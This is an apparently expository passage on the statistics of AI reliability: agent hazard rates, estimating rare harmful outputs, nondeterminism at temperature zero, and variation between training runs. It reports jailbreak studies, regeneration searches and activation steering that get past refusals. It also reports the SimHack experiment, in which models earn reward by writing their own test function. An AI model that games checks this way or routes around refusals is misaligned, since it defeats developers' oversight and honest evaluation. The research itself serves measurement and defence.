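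Ord judged that exponential curves, which have one parameter, fitted METR's data roughly as well overall as METR's two-parameter log-logistic curves, better for some agents and worse for others. He did no formal test and said that one was needed. The exponential model did not fit human performance. People succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but their measured rate there was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the human curve mixes people of different ability.

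He withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis that fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

The parameter s sets the time scale, and k sets whether the hazard falls (k < 1), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k > 1) over time. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better still, and the choice of curve matters greatly for short tasks. For an agent with a half-life of an hour, the longest task with a 99% success rate is about three seconds under a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 and 52 seconds under a constant hazard. According to Ord, the log-logistic figure is about twenty times the Weibull one.

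A falling hazard curve across many tasks doesn't prove that the hazard falls within any one of them, as Ord pointed out in a 2025 footnote. Suppose every task has a constant hazard, but half the tasks have a half-life of ten minutes and the other half ten hours. Then 26% of attempts fail in the first ten minutes, 18% of the remaining attempts fail in the next ten, and 11% of those left fail in the ten after that. The overall hazard falls because attempts at the harder tasks tend to fail sooner, so the attempts that remain are increasingly at the easier tasks.

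Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no log-logistic or Weibull curve of success against task length can rule out a hazard that rises within tasks, however precise the data. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. With a constant hazard, two runs of a 30-minute task face the same total hazard as one run of a 60-minute task. The curve for the chance that both runs succeed should therefore be the single-run curve shifted by exactly one doubling of task length, even if some tasks are much harder than others. A larger shift points to a falling hazard and a smaller one to a rising hazard.

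In METR's data, Zhao found no agent whose shift was clearly larger than one doubling. In an earlier release of the data, the shift was clearly smaller for all five of the strongest agents. In the newer release, that result disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks on which people had been timed. The analysis assumes that repeated runs are independent and that the mix of difficulty is the same at every task length. Even a small shift could mean only that long tasks are harder for agents than their human times suggest. To settle the question, researchers would need to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

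Chance explains only part of these failures. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. The curve mixes tasks that an agent can never do with tasks that it sometimes fails by chance, so an agent's half-life can't be converted into an error rate per token.

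### Outputs too rare to appear in tests

By the 3/p rule, showing that a model produces some dangerous output less than once in a million requests takes 3 million tests in which the output never appears. Unlike testers of ordinary software, a model's developers can also calculate the chance of a particular sentence without sampling it, by supplying the sentence and multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. But this gives the probability of only that exact wording, and a dangerous instruction can be worded in thousands of ways.

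Research on estimating such rare events in language models began with the narrower problem in which only the input is random. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, fed random strings of tokens to small models with one, two and four layers, used greedy decoding, and estimated how often a given token would come out next. They chose tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they measured by running about 4 billion inputs for each combination of model and input type. Each estimation method could then use only 65,536 runs.

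The most successful methods tested used importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from an altered distribution q, in which the rare output is more common, and weights each hit (an input that triggers the output) by p/q, where p is the input's original probability. A hit on an input that has become 1,000 times as likely counts as a thousandth of a hit. Another method doesn't need to find an input that triggers the output. It splits the model's internal activations into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and combines every first part with every second part, turning n samples into n² synthetic ones. It did worse than importance sampling but better than plain random sampling.

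Wu and Hilton acknowledged that single tokens are unrealistic targets, since a developer could block them. Several methods often returned an estimate of exactly zero, for which their error measure is undefined. They therefore adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, but a developer would not know these. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced the measure with one that can handle zeros and can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

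They also introduced a method that breaks a rare event into stages. For example, a one-in-a-billion event can be split into nine stages, each passed by one in ten of the samples that reach it, and a tester can estimate a one-in-ten chance with few samples. On models of one and four layers, this method beat the n² method when the measure penalized errors in both directions about equally. When the measure penalized underestimates much more heavily, the n² method could do better because it tends to overestimate, which is the safer mistake in a search for catastrophic failures.

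### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, studied sampled answers from commercial models. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled answer to it shows some unwanted behaviour. This is p(x, w) with that behaviour as the failure. From m test queries, they try to predict the highest elicitation probability among n queries in real use, where n is much larger than m.

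The method relies on a pattern from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries, one query in 10,000 will have a probability above about 0.002, and one in 100,000 above about 0.017. In practice the researchers compute a score, −log(−log p), for each query, where p is its elicitation probability, and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores.

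They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. To limit computing costs, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful text. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been very far off on average. Many of these probabilities are tiny, however, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, and the simpler method did so in 72%.

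They also forecast the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when each receives one sampled answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

For up to 500,000 queries, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude. The chance of seeing a behaviour at least once can be high even when no single query is likely to produce it. If a model receives a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the expected number of harmful answers is one a day, and the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%.

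Jones and colleagues assumed that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and did not study attackers who adapt. The fit also depends on only ten queries, so a different test set could change the forecast. The largest deployments they simulated had far fewer queries than the billions a day that commercial models receive, and it is unknown whether the straight line continues that far.

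Several groups have since looked for ways to estimate the chance of a rare answer to one prompt with less computation. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They add a vector to the model's internal activations to make it less likely to refuse, draw answers from this altered model, and weight them by how probable they were under the original. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, for which ordinary sampling would need 10 to 20 times as many. They also found that innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one prompt may not apply to similar prompts.

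In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model and periodically move the sampling budget towards partial answers that seem to be heading for the rare event. Dorman and colleagues borrow methods from statistical physics, but have demonstrated them only on a small model that writes children's stories. In large-scale testing, OpenAI estimates how common various behaviours will be by running models on prompts that resemble real use, but this loses resolution for the rarest events, according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026).

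### When somebody records the seed

A computer's random draws usually come from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that computes them from a starting number called the sampling seed, so the same seed always gives the same draws. If an operator records the seed, the prompt, the settings and the weights, and the servers compute the same scores again, the operator can reproduce a failure token for token. The failure then resembles one in ordinary software, with the seed as another input.

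The algebra allows this reading. Let f(x, s, w) equal 1 if the model fails on prompt x with seed s, and 0 if it does not. With P(s) as the probability of each seed, the per-input failure probability is an average over seeds:

p(x, w) = Σₛ P(s) · f(x, s, w)

If we treat the sampling seed as part of the input, then a question the model gets wrong one time in four is one for which a quarter of the seeds lead to a wrong answer. The probability of failure on demand, R(w), is the same if we treat the seed as random instead.

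People can learn less from a seed that causes a failure than from an ordinary input that does. A programmer who discovers that payroll software fails on one pay date can look for the cause and warn other users. Knowing that one seed gives a wrong answer to one prompt hardly helps with any other prompt. If a user changes a word, the scores shift slightly, and a draw of 0.89 that used to select the second token may now select the first. Wu and Hilton give a similar example in SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input. The function is deterministic, and finding an input that yields a particular output is computationally infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

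Seeds can't be treated as chance when somebody can choose them. A user who regenerates an answer 10,000 times is searching through seeds, and the 74% that Angell and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B came from such a search. If an operator used one seed for every request, a question that used to fail a quarter of the time would always fail or never fail, however often it was asked. Questions with similar scores would also tend to fail together because they would get the same random draws.

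When a user sends a prompt once and gets a fresh seed that nobody has examined, the chance of failure is p(x, w), even if the operator records the seed afterwards.

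## Why outputs still vary at temperature zero

Identical requests can return different text at temperature zero, even though the model no longer samples. Anthropic warns developers that results at this setting "will not be fully deterministic". The differences come from the arithmetic that produces the token scores.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1234, which it rounds to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 = 1238 rounds to 1240.

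Language models add up long lists of numbers at every layer, usually in a format called BF16. BF16 keeps 8 significant binary digits, equivalent to fewer than three decimal digits, so it rounds 1.00012 to 1. FP32, a more precise format, keeps 24 binary digits.

### How other requests change the order

Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), whose many cores work in parallel. To keep the cores busy, a server processes requests from different users together in a batch. In a large batch, each core can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. In a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split one long sum among several cores and combine the partial results. The order in which the server adds up a request's numbers can therefore depend on how many other requests are in the batch.

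Other requests in the same batch usually affect the output only through their number and length. One exception is a compressed number format whose scaling factor the software computes from the whole batch, so the text of other requests can also affect the rounding.

Besides varying the batching, a server may process a long prompt in pieces, reuse stored results from an earlier request that began the same way, or discard those results and compute them again (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026, *Vosti*). Each of these choices can change how the additions are grouped.

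Usually none of this changes the text, because the top token leads by a wide margin. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where the margin was small. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. By the softmax formula, the two scores differed by ln(49.75/43.91) = 0.125 in the first run and were practically equal in the second. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so if the scores lay in that range, one rounding step was enough to close the gap. After such a flip, the model continues from a different word, and the rest of the answer can differ too.

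### One question asked a thousand times

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes an experiment with Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. The company sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

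All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Since only eight answers differed from the rest at that point, nearly all the variety arose later in the text. Both versions are correct, because Queens is part of New York City, so answers can differ in wording without any of them being a failure.

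The company then replaced the kernels (the GPU programs that do the additions) with batch-invariant versions, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The new kernels were slower than the ordinary ones. The company tested them on a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, using a server with one GPU. Answering 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary kernels and 55 seconds with the new ones. Improving one of the new kernels reduced this to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than with the ordinary kernels, though the company had not tried hard to optimise the code.

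### The explanation from thread timing

One common explanation is the timing of the GPU's cores. If each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the results are added in whatever order the cores finish. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes them to dispute it.

Some GPU operations work like this, but a language model normally uses none of them when it generates text. The company multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got the same bits every time. A server that received the same requests in the same batches would also repeat its results exactly. In practice, the load on the server changes, so the batches change and the results can too. The company expects the same effect on other kinds of processor.

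The Feynman result supports this account, since kernels that removed the dependence on the batch also removed all the variation. But it involved only one prompt and one model, and there is at least one exception. According to the *Batch Invariance* documentation for vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, the batch-invariant mode replaces timing-dependent additions in the code for LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that customise a model. Thread timing may therefore contribute to the variation when a server runs models with these adapters in the ordinary mode.

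The measurements by Yuan and colleagues don't depend on who is right, because they changed the hardware and batch size deliberately.

### Effects on accuracy

They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion weights on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups at temperature zero, in percentage points. AIME'24 is a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and MATH500 is a larger set of mathematics problems.

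| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The "up to 9% variation" in the paper's abstract comes from the 9.15 figure, which is a standard deviation and so understates the gap between the best and worst scores. For twelve scores to have a standard deviation that large, the best and worst must be at least 17.5 points apart, or at least six problems on a 30-problem test.

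The same reasoning model's answers to AIME'24 varied in length by a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens, compared with about 210 for Qwen2.5. Longer answers give the top token more chances to flip, and Yuan and colleagues found that the two leading tokens were often nearly tied in reasoning models. On MATH500, more than 90% of the reasoning model's answers diverged somewhere in BF16, compared with only 2.2% in FP32. Its accuracy in BF16 varied by only about one point, so most of the diverging answers must have been right on every set-up or wrong on every set-up.

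Token probabilities fluctuated more with four GPUs than with two, slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S, and more with small batches than with large ones.

Variation from the serving set-up is harder to detect when the model also samples. Yuan and colleagues compared average accuracy across six set-ups at a temperature of 0.7. On AIME'24, with 64 attempts at each problem, the standard deviation for the Qwen-based reasoning model was 0.37 points in BF16 and 0.74 in FP32. FP32 is the more precise format, so rounding error is very unlikely to explain its larger spread, and much of that spread probably came from sampling. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that the numerical effect occurs in tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and is negligible near 0 and 1.

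A change in load alone can alter a model's answers on a single server. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave two larger models the 1,319 school mathematics problems of the GSM8K test at temperature zero. They sent 8 problems at a time, then 64, then all at once. For Qwen3-30B, the text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 484 and 16. Despite these changes, accuracy barely differed, with Qwen3-30B solving 1,236, 1,239 and 1,240 problems at the three loads.

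Customers of commercial services see larger variations. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* covers five hosted models on eight tasks, each run ten times with settings that should have made the output repeatable. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. Outsiders can't tell how much of this came from batching and how much from changes the providers made to their systems. Repeated runs can therefore give different results even when testers set the temperature to zero, as Rabanser and colleagues did with their agents. Bugs in serving software, such as those that affected Anthropic's models in 2025, are a separate problem.

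### Deterministic serving

Repeatable output helps engineers debug models and check a supplier's results. It also matters in reinforcement learning, where one program runs a model to generate answers and another adjusts the model's weights according to how good the answers were. The two programs often round differently, so the adjustments are based on slightly wrong probabilities. In one such run by Xin and colleagues, the average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 with ordinary kernels, while a run with matching arithmetic stayed stable.

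By 2026, the two main open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, both offered a repeatable mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a 34% slowdown from SGLang's mode. Xin and colleagues found that on models spread over several GPUs, the repeatable modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the ordinary ones. vLLM's mode is off by default and still in beta.

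These modes do not always produce identical scores. Qin and colleagues checked whether scores matched bit for bit when they changed the batch, the way the prompt was split or the reuse of stored results. On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed every test. On Gemma3-4B, which vLLM's developers do not list as a tested model, both programs' repeatable modes produced mismatches in every kind of test. vLLM matched in none of 90 comparisons between different ways of splitting the prompt. A mismatch in the scores need not change any token, and Qin and colleagues do not consider every mismatch a bug. They built their own serving program, Vosti, and used automated proof tools to verify that these changes cannot affect its scores. Vosti is slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang.

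Others have tried to reduce the slowdown. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the variation often comes from the code that selects a kernel according to the batch. They fixed the few values that this code reads, which brought the time per token to between 1.04 and 1.17 times normal. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the ordinary kernels but pads batches to a fixed shape. *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens at full speed, recomputes them in a fixed order and rolls back any that differ.

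Most of these methods guarantee the same output only on the same type of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) proposes kernels that would also produce bitwise identical results across GPU types.

The large commercial providers do not promise repeatability. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide describes a seed setting that makes outputs "(mostly) deterministic", and a code that customers can use to detect changes to the system behind the model. According to Microsoft's older guide, *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)*, answers can differ even when the seed and the code are the same, and longer answers tend to differ more. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, so its users cannot request greedy decoding. A blog post on tianpan.co (2026) claims that no major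 provider has put batch-invariant kernels into its general service. The post is weak evidence on its own, but its claim is consistent with the providers' warnings.

### Chance or an unrecorded input

Whether this variation is random depends on what counts as the input. Thinking Machines Lab points out that an inference server is deterministic if its input includes everything it is processing at the time. A user sees only their own request and can't predict the rest of the traffic, so the variation appears random to them.

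Xin and colleagues write the output as a function of the prompt, the sampling seed, the model, the hardware and software, and the state of the batch. At temperature zero the seed drops out. Let b stand for the state of the server, including the batch and any stored results. For a fixed installation, the per-input failure probability is then an average over server states, as it was over seeds when the model sampled:

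p(x, w) = Σ_b P(b) · f(x, b, w)

Here P(b) is the probability of server state b, and f is again 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. For most prompts f is the same in every state, so p(x, w) is still 0 or 1. Only prompts where a near-tie can change the answer from right to wrong have a p(x, w) between 0 and 1.

If we treat b as part of the input, the theory of random inputs still applies. Each ball's number now identifies a prompt and a server state together, and it still determines the ball's colour. The operational profile must then include server states as well as prompts. Testing real prompts on a quiet server draws from the wrong urn, as with the records from places with good GPS reception.

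If b is treated as chance instead, the 3/p rule holds only if that randomness is independent from one demand to the next. Server states are not independent, because requests that arrive together may share a batch, and a busy hour affects thousands of requests. A tester who sends 3,000 prompts in one burst may see only a narrow range of states, so if none of them fail, that is weak evidence about other times of day. A tester who treats load as an input will know to spread the tests over different hours.

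On GSM8K, Qwen3-30B's final answer depended on the load for 33 of 1,319 problems, or 2.5%. Moving between those three loads could therefore have changed its failure rate by at most 2.5 percentage points, and actually changed it by 0.3. This is minor for a model that fails on 6% of problems. It would matter a great deal for a claim of one failure in 1,000, although a model that good would probably have fewer near-ties.

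An operator that records the server states could in principle replay a failure exactly. It can also use batch-invariant kernels to remove b from the formula, which makes p(x, w) either 0 or 1 for every prompt but does not make the model more accurate. A customer of a commercial service can do neither and can only test through the live service, at the times and loads at which it will be used.

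## How training runs of the same recipe come to fail differently

Turning off sampling and installing batch-invariant kernels does not remove the faults a model acquired in training, and another run of the same recipe would have produced somewhat different faults. To measure these differences, researchers have repeated training runs, often only two or three times, but 60,000 times in one project. Some concluded that the differences hardly matter. Others found that models trained from the same recipe scored alike on the usual test but behaved very differently on unusual inputs.

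### What differs between two runs

Besides random starting weights and a random order of the training examples, many recipes use dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's internal units at each step so that the network doesn't come to depend on a few of them. Recipes for image classifiers often flip, shift or partly blank out each picture at random. One training seed usually fixes all of these choices.

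Even then, two runs can differ because GPUs may round differently from run to run, as they do when a server generates text. Training magnifies these differences because each step starts from the weights left by the previous step. In 2021, Cecilia Summers and Michael Dinneen changed a single bit of a network's starting weights and found that the finished networks disagreed as much as networks trained from different seeds. Jordan (2023) repeated the experiment in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* and got the same result, though it depended on how long the networks trained.

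Training's sensitivity to tiny changes may be why researchers disagree about which random choice matters most. Jordan cites two studies in which the starting weights mattered more than the order of the data, and one in which the order mattered more. If changing one bit is enough to send training down another path, two runs that share only their data order should end up about as far apart as two unrelated runs.

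Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models with a billion weights in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. Such models are first pretrained to predict text from a huge collection of documents, then post-trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The researchers sent each model 3,212 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. They sampled 20 answers to each prompt, recorded how often the model failed to refuse, and correlated these rates between pairs of models. After a correction for sampling noise, a correlation near 1 means that the same prompts break both models.

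| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run, with different post-training seeds | 0.985 |
| Pretraining data and seed, but separate runs | 0.844 |
| Pretraining data only | 0.814 |

Repeating a pretraining run with the same seed produced nearly a new model. Two reruns on the same hardware and software, with dropout off, still reached only 0.851, so GPU rounding was enough to make them differ. Sharing only the starting weights or only the data order made no measurable difference.

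Reinforcement learning adds another source of variation because the model learns from its own attempts at a task, so random sampling affects what it learns from next.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied this using coding problems with a deliberate loophole. The prompt said that a function would test the solution, but the model could write that function itself and so pass without solving the problem. Earning a reward this way is called reward hacking. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion weights ten times on each of eight recipes and recorded the step in each run at which at least half of the model's attempts were hacks.

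To measure the spread, the researchers used the median of five runs to predict the median of the other five. The prediction was off by 24% on average, and by 45% for the recipe that put the problems most prone to hacking last. One recipe had an error of zero, presumably because most of its runs never reached the threshold and they recorded the last step instead. Without it, the average error would be 27%.

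A spread like this can arise when runs discover a rare loophole at different times. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 exploits the loophole at first, and each training step includes 256 attempts, the usual number in these experiments. Half of the runs will then find the loophole within 27 steps, but one in ten will still not have found it after 90. Once a run finds it, training makes hacking more common, so early luck affects the rest of the run.

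### Many networks that pass the same test

Training data rarely determine a network completely. A network may have millions or billions of weights, and very different settings of them can fit the same examples equally well. Similarly, if we know only that two numbers add up to 10, they could be 5 and 5 or 9 and 1, and the difference between them could be 0 or 8.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed how much random differences between training runs can matter. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, by continuing its training on the narrower task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of the small final layer that outputs the label.

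On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The copies also made largely the same mistakes. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the 9,815 sentence pairs, and on 72% of the sentence pairs, either all 100 copies were right or all 100 were wrong.

The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, a harder test that targets shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another whenever it contains only words from the other. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a network that relies on the shortcut will answer that it does. On pairs like this one, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%. On pairs in which a phrase such as "behind the manager" interrupts the sentence, it ranged from 4% to 76%.

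No copy scored above 4% when the first sentence was in the passive voice ("The senators were helped by the managers"), so that weakness came from the recipe, as in System A. The failures on swapped sentences look more like those of System C, which depend on the run.

An ordinary test could not have revealed the difference. If swapped sentences made up one pair in 1,000, the gap between the best and worst copies on them would change the overall score by only 0.066 percentage points, while the copies' scores on the standard test already differed by up to 1.2 points.

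McCoy and colleagues suggested that training has many equally good end points and that which one a run reaches is close to arbitrary. Later work on the same 100 networks supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the copies that relied on word overlap and those that used sentence structure lie in separate basins, regions of low training error with higher error between them. McCoy and colleagues had repeated only the fine-tuning, and conjectured that repeating BERT's pretraining would make the copies vary even more.

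D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. Such a pipeline has no way to select the model that will also do well on other kinds of data.

A fault in the data causes a different kind of failure from an underspecified pipeline. For example, one skin cancer classifier learned to rely on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks help to predict cancer in the training images, so any run that minimises its errors should learn to use them. Two runs of an underspecified pipeline can instead learn different shortcuts, or one can learn a shortcut while the other learns none.

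Researchers can tell the two problems apart by training several copies and giving them stress tests, which check a particular behaviour that an average score can hide. A tester might compare results for patients with different skin types, add noise to images, or change one detail of an input and see whether the answer changes. If every copy gets worse by about the same amount, the fault probably lies in the data. If only some copies fail, the pipeline is underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues found evidence of underspecification in every application they examined, including computer vision, medical imaging, language and predictions from health records.

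Adding ordinary test data wouldn't solve the problem, because all the candidate models do well on it. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for each behaviour an application needs, and their results suggest that training can enforce such behaviour without lowering scores on ordinary test data.

### The case that the differences are mostly harmless

Jordan reached a more reassuring conclusion after training small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. He ran the recipe 60,000 times at each of four training lengths. At the longest, the networks classified 94.42% of the 10,000 test photographs correctly on average, and the best run scored 1.4 percentage points higher than the worst.

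He then split the test photographs into two halves. The quarter of networks that did best on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other. A developer who trained many copies and kept the best-scoring one would therefore gain almost nothing on new photographs.

Each network's mistakes were almost independent of one another. For example, 36.2% of the runs classified one photograph correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these results were independent, 21.97% of the runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. The shares of runs that got these photographs wrong, 63.8% and 39.3%, are estimates of θ(x), the difficulty that Littlewood and colleagues doubted anyone could measure for ordinary software.

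If the mistakes are independent, the variance of the test error between runs is

(1/n²) · Σᵢ θ(xᵢ) · (1 − θ(xᵢ))

where n is the number of test photographs and the sum covers all of them. For CIFAR-10, this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. The variance shrinks as n grows, much as the share of heads settles down over many tosses. Jordan estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of new photographs varies between runs by a standard deviation of only 0.033 points, and he found nearly the same figure for ImageNet, a much larger collection.

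He also proved that some variation in error rate on a finite test is unavoidable if the networks are calibrated as a group. This means, for example, that if 30% of the networks label certain photographs as cats, about 30% of those photographs do show cats. For a task with two classes and an average error rate of 5%, the proof implies a standard deviation of about 0.16 percentage points on a test of 10,000 photographs, even if every run is equally good.

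Jordan himself found two exceptions. One was a larger version of BERT, whose fine-tuning is known to be unstable. He fine-tuned it 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases and estimated that its true accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for a smaller version fine-tuned as many times. The other was test data unlike the training data. Across 1,000 separately trained copies of an ImageNet classifier, the standard deviation rose from 0.034 points on ordinary photographs to 0.257 on sketches, an increase he could not explain.

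These exceptions largely reconcile his results with the earlier ones, because HANS and the stress tests also use inputs unlike the training data. His measurements also can't rule out differences between runs on very rare inputs. Suppose a certain kind of photograph makes up 1 in 10,000 of those in use, and half of all runs always fail on it while the other half never do. That would contribute a standard deviation of 0.005 points to overall accuracy, and a test of 10,000 photographs would contain about one example. The variation would be harmless for sorting holiday pictures. But if a system may fail on only 1 in 100,000 photographs, half of the runs would fail ten times as often as allowed because of that kind of photograph alone.

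In the risk model, R(w) can be nearly the same for every run while p(x, w) for a particular input x varies widely between runs. Averages over common inputs mostly support Jordan's interpretation, while tests of rare or unfamiliar inputs mostly support that of McCoy and D'Amour.

### Repeated pretraining

Language models take more compute to retrain from scratch. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembled 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally similar across the ten runs at each size. The two exceptions were both 410-million-weight models whose training error jumped suddenly during training. With two unstable runs out of ten at that size, the 95% interval for the underlying share is about 3% to 56%, too wide to say how common such runs are.

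Individual answers were less stable. The researchers measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa settled at about 0.5, which means that two runs chose the same answer to a four-option question roughly 62% of the time, if the answers were spread evenly over the options. Some of this disagreement must come from guessing, because the models were weak and did no better than chance on the harder tests.

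Larger models may agree more across seeds than smaller ones. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from different seeds. The larger models' predictions converged again late in training, while the smaller models' never did. The models also agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones, and a score averaged over ordinary text depends mostly on the frequent words.

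Increasing model size alone has not removed the variation in benchmark scores, however. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the accuracy of models with 1.3 billion weights varied greatly over eight seeds, even when the order of the data was fixed, although one common benchmark was relatively stable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) repeated one recipe with three seeds, using models with 3 billion weights, and the average scores were 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5. But the apparent effect of the training method on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so the method could have appeared to hurt or help grammar depending on the seed.

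### Safety behaviour from one run to the next

The jailbreak experiment by Chang and colleagues was one of the few early studies of behaviour that matters for safety, and it was larger than most. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets and post-trained each model twice, which gave 150 models. The correlation in jailbreak success averaged 0.984 between models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 between models from different runs on the same data, and 0.779 between models trained on different data. Which jailbreaks worked therefore depended much more on the pretraining run than on the data.

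The differences were distinctive enough to identify a run. Given one model's refusal rates, the researchers picked out the other model from the same pretraining run among all 75 candidates every time. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, they still succeeded 98% of the time.

Models from different runs also had many weaknesses in common. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked about 93% as often on a model from another run on the same data. The ranking of 91 attack templates, each a standard wrapping for a harmful request, was less stable. The most successful template on one model was also the most successful on a second model in 67% of cases if the two shared a pretraining run, and in 27% if they shared only the data.

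Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variance in the overall jailbreak success rate to the data, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed. Even so, a researcher who trained one model on each of two datasets to compare them would have ranked them in the wrong order 23% of the time, judged against the average of all six models per dataset.

The automatic judge in this experiment often missed refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 53%, but a check of its labels lowered the estimate to about 28%. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand and found the same kind of difference between runs, though with a wide margin of error.

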